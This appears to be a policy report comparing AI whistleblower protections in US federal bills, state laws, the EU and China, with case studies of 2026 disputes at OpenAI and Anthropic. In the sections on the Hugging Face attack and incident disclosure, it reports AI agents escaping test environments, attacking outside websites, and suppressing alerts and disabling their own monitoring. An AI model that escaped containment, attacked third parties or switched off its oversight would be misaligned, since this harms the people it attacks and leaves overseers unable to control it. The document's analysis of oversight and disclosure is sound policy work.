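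The standard still excludes many concerns. A researcher who found that a particular model could shut down the pumps at a common type of water plant would probably meet it. Someone who believed that models would escape human control in a few years would have difficulty, because that danger has no definite date, place or mechanism. Some of the worries behind the June 2024 "right to warn" letter were this general.

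### The proposals of 2026

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. By June 2026 the committee had taken no recorded action on the bill, and only one of its 23 members had cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley's office publicised a letter in which 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to back the bill, arguing that AI insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

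In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as S. 1792 in an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with covering contractors as well as employees, which S. 1792 already does. For an insider, the main difference between the amendment and S. 1792 is how likely each is to become law.

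The same month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. Section 113 would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees and contractors, and would provide the same double back pay as S. 1792. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection only for reports of violations of federal AI law. An employee who warned of a danger that broke no law would apparently have no protection.

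Obernolte and Trahan then took the rules for frontier developers out of the draft and introduced them on 23 July as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), without the draft's whistleblower section. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes nine sections, none of which protects employees from retaliation.

The FRONTIER Act would nevertheless give insiders much more to report. Unlike SB 53, it would treat loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The fine could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, so concealing an incident for a month could cost $30 million, enough to fund a sizeable reward if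 Congress created one. If the act had been in force when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the company would probably have had to tell the federal government.

It would also let the Secretary of Commerce act on a warning by suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order could last up to 45 days. After a full written finding, an order could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh evidence. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have to refer any such risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But if the organisation's managers refused to make the referral, the Act would not protect an analyst there who went to the Secretary alone.

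Members of the public could report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence, and the department would have to limit access to the reports to officials with a specific need to know. Confidentiality reduces the chance of retaliation but gives an employee no remedy if the company works out who sent the report.

The FRONTIER Act and S. 1792 would work best together. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers under federal law to follow their own safety frameworks, and S. 1792 would protect reports of any federal violation connected with AI. If only the FRONTIER Act passed, insiders would have to rely on whatever protection their state's law provided. With S. 1792 alone, they could safely report a dangerous model to officials who had no clear power to stop its release.

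### What would happen to state law

S. 1792 contains nothing that would displace state law, so an employee in California could use both the bill and state law. The Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not laws of general application, such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. SB 53's special protection for safety staff applies only to frontier developers, so a court might well decide that the Act suspends it.

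The FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating how frontier developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets in their summary. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argue that developers need one national standard instead of a patchwork. The bill does not list retaliation among the subjects it would bar states from regulating. SB 53's employee protections also have their own definitions, separate from its disclosure rules, so they could survive even if those rules did not. Section 1102.5 would probably survive too, and because it protects reports of both federal and state violations, Californian employees could rely on it when reporting a breach of the FRONTIER Act.

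| Proposal | Last recorded step | Protects reports of violations | Protects warnings of lawful dangers | Displaces state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Sent to a Senate committee in May 2025; no further action by June 2026 | Yes, of federal law | Yes | No |
| Defence bill amendment | Proposed in June 2026 | Yes, of federal law | Yes | Nothing comparable in S. 1792, on which it is modelled |
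| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, of federal AI law | Apparently not | Yes, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Sent to House committees on 23 July 2026 | No | No | Yes, on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

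The White House accord of September 2026 is the voluntary alternative to legislation. Companies can act on it without waiting for Congress, but it cannot change employment law. An insider who revealed that a company was ignoring the accord would not be reporting a violation of law, and a dismissed employee could not use the company's breach as grounds for a complaint to the Labor Department.

### What advocates want changed

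Gitau and colleagues support S. 1792 but would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. A company could add a weak filter to a dangerous model, then argue that it had responded and that the employee therefore had no violation to report. Gitau and colleagues believe employees would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. This slightly overstates the burden, because a reasonable belief about each would be enough, but even that is more than a federal employee has to show.

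The wording also causes a problem for the first person to notice a danger. When an engineer tells a manager about a result nobody else has seen, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it cannot have failed to respond. Read literally, the bill would protect the engineer's second warning better than the first. A court might avoid such an odd result, but deleting the phrase would remove the doubt.

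Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators, who often test a model under a partnership between their organisation and the developer. S. 1792 appears to stop an evaluation organisation from dismissing a researcher for reporting a developer to the government, but it does not stop the developer from cutting off the researcher's access or ending the partnership. It also would not clearly protect a researcher who told the developer's managers about a danger, because it covers internal reports only when they go to people at the researcher's employer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Supreme Court has read as protecting employees of a public company's contractors.

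Another gap in S. 1792 is that it covers violations of federal law but not of state law or company rules, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would also need to show a federal violation or a specific danger. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would add failures to follow a company's internal safety protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. LawAI has warned that such a rule could discourage companies from writing strict protocols. Gitau and colleagues avoid that drawback by proposing to cover violations of state AI laws, which would cover breaches of company frameworks only where a state has made them binding.

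Many employees of frontier developers hold US work visas that depend on their employer. Dismissal can force them to leave the country, and double back pay years later does not undo that. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and letting the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending. They also propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, as California already does.

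S. 1792 would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report, but a company could still put intimidating language in its contracts. Employees who did not know the law might believe it and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues also propose making it illegal to impede a report at all, modeled on the securities rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024. This would help the ordinary employee more than a larger award would, because it does not require anyone to report first and sue later.

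The proposed penalties are more debatable. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, and prison for managers who knowingly take part. They tie the fines to revenue because AI companies often take in more than $5 billion a year and could ignore a small fixed sum. Tying fines to revenue is reasonable, but the threat of prison might make managers afraid to discipline an employee who reported a concern and later performed badly for unrelated reasons.

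### Trade secrets and policy disagreements

A report about a dangerous model may contain trade secrets or explain how to misuse the model. If it reached a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, it could do more harm than the danger it described. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting only reports to the government and inside the company. The bill would not protect an employee who took a former employer's training methods to a rival, or who posted a working cyberattack online to prove a point. It also covers only "lawful" acts, so a company could still punish someone for stealing model weights to show that they were badly guarded.

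Federal officials already have a duty to keep such information secret. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to reveal trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information in response to public records requests. Members of Congress are harder to control because the Constitution gives them immunity for what they say in debate. A careless member could read out a security flaw on the House floor without legal consequences. The bill could instead name a few committees with secure facilities, but then an insider would depend on those committees taking an interest.

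The word "lawful" could also hurt honest employees. The immunity in federal trade secret law covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 defines "AI violation" to include an inadequate response to a danger, but it does not make such a response illegal. If an engineer revealed trade secrets to warn of a danger that broke no law, the company could therefore argue that the engineer had no immunity, so the disclosure was unlawful and the bill did not protect it. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to every report that the bill covers.

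Companies also worry that employees will present ordinary disagreements as dangers. A researcher who opposes developing frontier AI, or who loses an argument about a release date, might complain to the government. Federal agencies have had the same problem with their own staff. The law for federal employees does not protect a complaint about a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals a violation, a substantial and specific danger, or other serious wrongdoing. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could have reached it.

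S. 1792 has no equivalent sentence about policy decisions, and adding one would take little protection away from genuine whistleblowers. Some disputes would remain. If competent researchers disagree about what a test result means, a disinterested observer could reasonably take the alarming view, so an employee who takes it will often be protected. That seems acceptable, because the bill would not oblige the government to act on the report, and the company would lose only the right to punish the person who made it.

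### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents from January 2027. The act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which already protects people who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 covers current and former employees and individual contractors in every industry.

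Employees in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer about a problem, and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem, before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably expect a supervisor to conceal evidence. A court can order the employer to give the employee their job back, pay lost wages and pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and can add punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious. New York also treats an employer's threat to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, which addresses part of the problem Gitau and colleagues see in S. 1792.

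Illinois has passed a frontier law, SB 315, but an employee there can also rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, the Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They may tell a supervisor or go directly to a government agency. Good faith is easier to establish than a reasonable belief because it depends on the employee's honesty, not on what an outsider would have concluded.

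These two states therefore protect warnings about dangers far too small to count under SB 53. The laws matter less for frontier AI than they appear to, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Still, a company's employees in New York could have stronger rights than their colleagues in San Francisco who trained the model.

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has extended the directive to breaches of that Act. Before then, an insider had protection only if the facts fell under a field already listed, such as product safety or data protection.

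The directive covers many people whom SB 53 leaves out, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's report. If someone reports a breach and then suffers a detriment, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. A report that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets, so EU whistleblowers do not face the uncertainty that the word "lawful" creates in S. 1792.

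The directive protects reports of dangers only if they involve a breach, but its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act also imposes broad duties, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, including serious risks to public health and safety. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model with a weak safeguard may therefore be breaking EU law, even though the same decision would be legal in most of the United States. This difference comes more from the safety rules than from the whistleblower rules.

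In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Insiders can report anonymously, and officials can ask them follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox without learning who they are. These questions are valuable because a single anonymous message about a test result may be impossible to assess. An employee in San Francisco could also send information, but European employment law would provide little practical help if they were fired in California.

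### One warning under each law

Suppose a safety engineer at a large frontier developer finds that its new model can disable the safety equipment at a common type of chemical plant. A successful attack would probably kill about 20 people. The developer has followed its framework and broken no American law. Its managers add a filter that the engineer can defeat in an afternoon, and decide to release the model. The engineer objects to the managers, then confidentially warns a government agency. The company fires the engineer in response.

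| Law or proposal | Status | Does the engineer have protection? |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | In force | No. The danger is below SB 53's threshold, and there is no violation to report. |
| S. 1792 and the defence bill amendment | Proposed | Probably, but the company could argue that the filter was an appropriate response. |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Apparently not, because the company has not violated federal AI law. |
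| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No. It has no ban on retaliation. |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No. It gives the engineer no right to sue. |
| New York: section 740 | In force | Yes. The engineer told the company first and described a specific danger. |
| Illinois: Whistleblower Act | In force | Yes, if the engineer acted in good faith. |
| EU: directive and AI Act | In force | Probably, because the weak filter may breach the duty to mitigate systemic risks. |

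If the likely death toll were 200, California would also protect the engineer, provided the agency was federal or the report went to the Attorney General. A contractor with the same evidence would have a claim in New York but not under SB 53. If the engineer went to a newspaper instead, none of the American laws or bills in the table would clearly protect the engineer. The EU directive might, if the danger was imminent or the authorities had failed to act on an earlier report.

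Protecting the engineer also does not determine whether anyone stops the release. An engineer in New York might keep their job after giving a warning, but the US agency that received it would have no clear power to block a lawful release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not apply, because the Act uses the same numerical threshold as SB 53. A European engineer's warning could lead to an order against the company, because the European Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk and, if necessary, can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

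## The 2026 disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic

The engineer's case is simple because the company fired the engineer for warning the government. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside evaluators, and the company and the researchers disagree about why. A few weeks earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic to warn the public that AI could kill everyone. Both disputes followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI learned about from the victim.

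### The October dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research group OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

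A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI has not made its specific reasons public, so the reasons in this table come from the researchers' statements.

| | What OpenAI reportedly objected to | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that the company was still writing |
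| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to end it, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni's outside contacts were about monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it misbehaving. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to preserving it, and says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. The three also deny leaking to The Information for its 1 September article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

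OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

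The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have fired Korbak for what he told METR, as he says, and still have had no objection to his raising safety concerns. The main question is whether he broke a rule, and only OpenAI could settle it, by publishing the rule and describing what he shared. Employers often keep such details private, sometimes to protect the people they dismissed, but that justification is weaker here because these three have discussed the reasons publicly.

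More details emerged at the end of October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The setting may also have erased the messages that would show who is right. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

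In their letter, the three researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR and other evaluators less access. On 12 September, Sam Altman had publicly supported giving evaluators "employee-like access". Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with an outside evaluator (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups. Clear rules would also let the company discipline a careless employee without making everyone else afraid to talk to an evaluator.

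Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. The letter has no legal force, and the lawmakers belonged to the minority party, which cannot issue subpoenas. None of the researchers appears to have announced a legal claim.

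OpenAI had also dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Even if she was dismissed for her opposition, SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because an adult mode is far from being a catastrophic risk.

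### Is talking to an evaluator a protected disclosure?

SB 53 and section 1102.5 probably don't protect reports to METR, Redwood Research or the other AI companies in Balesni's project. They protect reports only to public authorities and certain people inside the company. METR and Redwood Research are private non-profits, and the other AI companies are competitors.

Both laws cover reports to a colleague with power to investigate only if that colleague is an employee, and METR's staff were not OpenAI's employees. This is the problem with Korbak's best argument, which would be that METR stood in for the people inside the company with authority to investigate because OpenAI had appointed it to do so. It also doesn't matter that talking to METR was part of his job, because section 1102.5 protects reports that employees make as part of their duties only if those reports go to someone on its list.

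To be protected, the conversations must also have revealed a violation or a catastrophic danger. The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers describe the conversations as ordinary collaboration and do not claim to have told METR about a violation. That description helps them answer the charge of misconduct but makes it harder for them to claim retaliation.

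They would have a stronger case if they had also raised a violation inside OpenAI. If one of them had told a manager that the company was ignoring a commitment in its safety framework to monitor its models, that report would be protected, whatever the same person later said to METR. Korbak and Balesni would almost certainly count as covered employees under SB 53. Wang probably would too, since she helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

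The researcher would then have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, so a report made after early July would help the researcher a great deal. OpenAI could argue that it gave each researcher a different reason, and the reason it gave Wang would be the hardest to connect with any safety concern. The researchers could argue that the dismissals came about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident.

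If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. It would want to produce a written policy in force when they spoke, a record of what each disclosed, and examples of other employees it had dismissed for the same thing. The researchers write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". If that is true, OpenAI would have trouble proving that they broke a clear rule. If they made no protected report, OpenAI would not have to prove any of this, because it can dismiss most of its staff at will.

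Section 1102.5 also forbids a company to punish employees because it believes they may go to the government. The timing would fit such a claim, since California's Attorney General opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, but no evidence has emerged that OpenAI feared what the three might tell the state.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not fill this gap, because it does not cover reports to private evaluators either. METR is arguably the kind of independent organisation that the "right to warn" letter said employees should be able to reach, and OpenAI had chosen it in this case.

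It makes sense to leave private groups out, because an employee could otherwise give trade secrets to any sympathetic organisation, including one with poor security or ties to a rival, and claim protection. Congress could avoid this by protecting disclosures only to evaluators that the government has licensed, such as the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, or that the developer has appointed. The evaluator would already have a duty of confidentiality, and the developer would have little basis for objecting that it did not trust an organisation it had hired.

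### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September, Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his equity. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, but did not allege that either had broken a particular rule.

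Several people still at Anthropic agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger called him "correct", and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen within a few years. In 2024, only one current employee of any frontier developer signed the "right to warn" letter by name. By autumn 2026, open warnings had become more common at OpenAI too, where 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues.

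Coxon needed little legal protection because he resigned before anyone could fire him and could describe his colleagues' fears without revealing a test result or a trade secret. Because his account lacked such details, it gave a regulator nothing to investigate. If Anthropic had fired him for the same post, American whistleblower law would probably not have helped, because he told the public instead of an authority and his warning was probably too general to meet the federal "substantial and specific" standard.

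The warning nevertheless got much attention in Congress. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier staff warnings had received, including from lawmakers who seldom joined debates about AI. Dozens of members called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and most of the sources who spoke to Solender gave it a decent chance.

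Few of these ideas began with Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with the majority leader, John Thune. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it for some time. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed Congress. Coxon probably added urgency to plans lawmakers already had.

Republican leaders showed little sign of that urgency. The House had only four more working days before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres rather than AI safety. Some Democrats were sceptical too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A warning about a specific breach would have been easier for a lawmaker to check than a prediction.

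On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. He stood by his warning, according to CBS News. The council had also called representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to the hearing, and subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit when it did not respond, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). An insider's public warning can therefore lead officials to question companies that would otherwise have stayed silent, even if the warning contains no evidence of a breach.

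One of the bills before the council, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of any fines AI companies paid as a result of their reports. Coxon would have earned nothing under it, since he reported no violation. Someone who reported that a company had skipped a required test could receive a payment.

### How the OpenAI incidents came to light

By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days later, and had not realised until then that it had lost control of its agents. California Attorney General Bonta cites this account in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks.

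News reports differ on who told the public first. Koch writes that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. ABC News begins the story with OpenAI's disclosure, which *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) dates to 21 July. Both accounts can be true if Hugging Face first announced a break-in and OpenAI then identified its own agents as the attackers. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company could not have kept the break-in secret because Hugging Face already knew about it.

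OpenAI had more control over news of the later incidents. Koch, a critic of the company who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, lists attacks on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and several US government sites. Outside investigators uncovered at least one incident that OpenAI had left undisclosed for weeks. The company also refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Altman said of the delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked".

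| Event | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | The victim told OpenAI, which announced its agents' role on 21 July |
| Attack on a German-language wiki | Reuters reported it on 4 September as a previously undisclosed escape |
| Attacks on an Australian Medicare site and US agencies' websites | The New York Times reported them on 23 and 25 September |
| Agents inside OpenAI suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring | OpenAI reported it in early October |
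| More than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI admitted it to the Attorney General's office, which had subpoenaed the company |

No employee is publicly known to have been the first to reveal any of these events. Journalists may have had confidential sources inside the company, so employees could have played a larger part than the table suggests. In the Hugging Face case, even perfect legal protection would not have produced a report if nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were attacking another company.

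Employees had noticed the weakness that made the attack harder to detect. Months before the attack, two of them warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Casar had asked OpenAI about the attack in an earlier letter, but the company's reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings.

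This suggests that insiders may be better at reporting missing safeguards than at reporting incidents. A safeguard can be missing for months, and the people who would have to build or run it know that it is. An incident such as an escape may be over within days, and staff may be unable to see it because the safeguard is missing. But this evidence comes from a single case, and hindsight makes it look stronger. Employees at a large company raise many concerns, and journalists have little reason to look for the ones that came to nothing.

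The two employees reported internally, and their warning went no further than the executives who wanted to release the models. Whether they could safely have gone to the Attorney General depends on what OpenAI had promised. If its framework committed it to monitoring such tests, the lack of monitoring violated SB 53, and section 1102.5 would have protected them. If it had made no such promise, they would have needed to be covered employees with reason to fear a catastrophe, and a break-in that caused less than $1 billion in damage would not have been enough.

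Better software might also have caught the agents. OpenAI said on 29 October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That would be a great improvement, but the replay was an easy test because the developers knew what kind of attack the monitors had to find. Relying on software alone is also risky because some agents can switch off their own monitoring, as some of OpenAI's did. Someone still has to notice that the alerts have stopped, and managers have to listen to that person.

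METR, an outside evaluator, could not have prevented the attack because OpenAI brought it in afterwards, but its report in late August gave the public an account that OpenAI had not written. Korbak's work made him one of the people METR depended on. If OpenAI's remaining staff now hesitate to speak freely to evaluators, later reports could be less complete, and readers would have no easy way to tell.

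### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it tested them. He says OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant oversight, but removed protections from experimental models, broke its internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that it could not contain the models. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

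Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint's title page cites two older California laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, and neither the title page nor the opening allegations mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, so a violation of SB 53 could support a claim under it. But Bonta can argue that OpenAI's practices were unfair and its promises misleading without proving such a violation. That avoids a weakness in the state's position, since a state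 official had testified in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

Bonta's use of the Unfair Competition Law could matter to insiders at other companies, because Section 1102.5 protects reports of a suspected violation of any state statute. An employee outside the safety team who knows that a developer lied about its test environment can now point to the state's lawsuit as a reason to think the lie was illegal. The employee would not have to foresee 50 deaths or work out whether an escape counted as a critical safety incident. If the court rejects Bonta's theory, later whistleblowers would find that argument harder to make.

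Bonta, the California Attorney General, also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Pusateri told Boone that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, but officials have to know what to ask for and whether anything is missing. An employee who had worked on the incidents could tell them both, and section 1102.5 would protect that employee if they had reasonable cause to believe that the documents would reveal a violation.

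## What Chinese AI companies must report to the state

China requires companies to report many incidents within hours. In California, by contrast, investigators had to subpoena OpenAI for details of incidents that the company had no duty to report. Most of China's reporting duties come from general cybersecurity law, which applies to AI companies because they run networks and supply software. Separate rules cover generative AI services.

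The main statute is the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. An amended version came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A new article on AI commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision but gives companies no new duty to report. The older reporting duties matter more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated them in full in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

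### Cybersecurity incidents

Article 27 of the law requires network operators to report incidents that endanger cybersecurity. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, set out the details in measures that took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that earlier laws already imposed the underlying duties. According to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's guide, "network operator" will probably include a wide range of businesses in every sector, so an AI laboratory would almost certainly qualify.

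An incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software fault, human action or a natural disaster. An attack by an AI agent could therefore count even if nobody intended it.

The measures sort incidents into four grades, and companies need not report the lowest, "general". According to Zhong Lun, an ordinary company's incident normally reaches the second grade, "relatively significant", if it does any of the following:

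- disrupts essential services for more than 100,000 people, or for over 30% of the population of a prefecture;
- exposes important data in a way that poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability;
- leaks the personal information of more than 1 million people;
- causes direct losses of more than RMB 5 million (about $735,000).

The two higher grades are "major" and "especially major". A 2023 draft of the grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, set the threshold for "especially major" at RMB 100 million in losses or a leak affecting more than 100 million people.

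The deadline depends on who runs the network. The CAC explained the deadlines in a question-and-answer document, Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025).

| Network | First report goes to | Deadline | If the incident is major or especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as power or finance | The department that protects the sector, and the police | 1 hour | The department tells the CAC and the national police ministry within 30 minutes |
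| Central government bodies and their affiliates | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| All others, including most private AI companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

Companies must also tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime. The first report names the affected systems and describes the incident, its grade, the harm and the company's response. If the company does not yet know the cause or how the incident will develop, it can add that later. Within 30 days of finishing its response, it must send a summary covering the causes, who was responsible and what it has changed.

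A company that fails to report is first ordered to correct the failure and given a warning, and it may be fined RMB 10,000–50,000 (about $1,500–7,400). Fines rise if it refuses to comply or the failure has serious consequences, and can reach RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are exceptionally severe. The managers responsible can also be fined up to RMB 1 million each. Zhong Lun notes that a separate law allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual turnover if personal information is involved.

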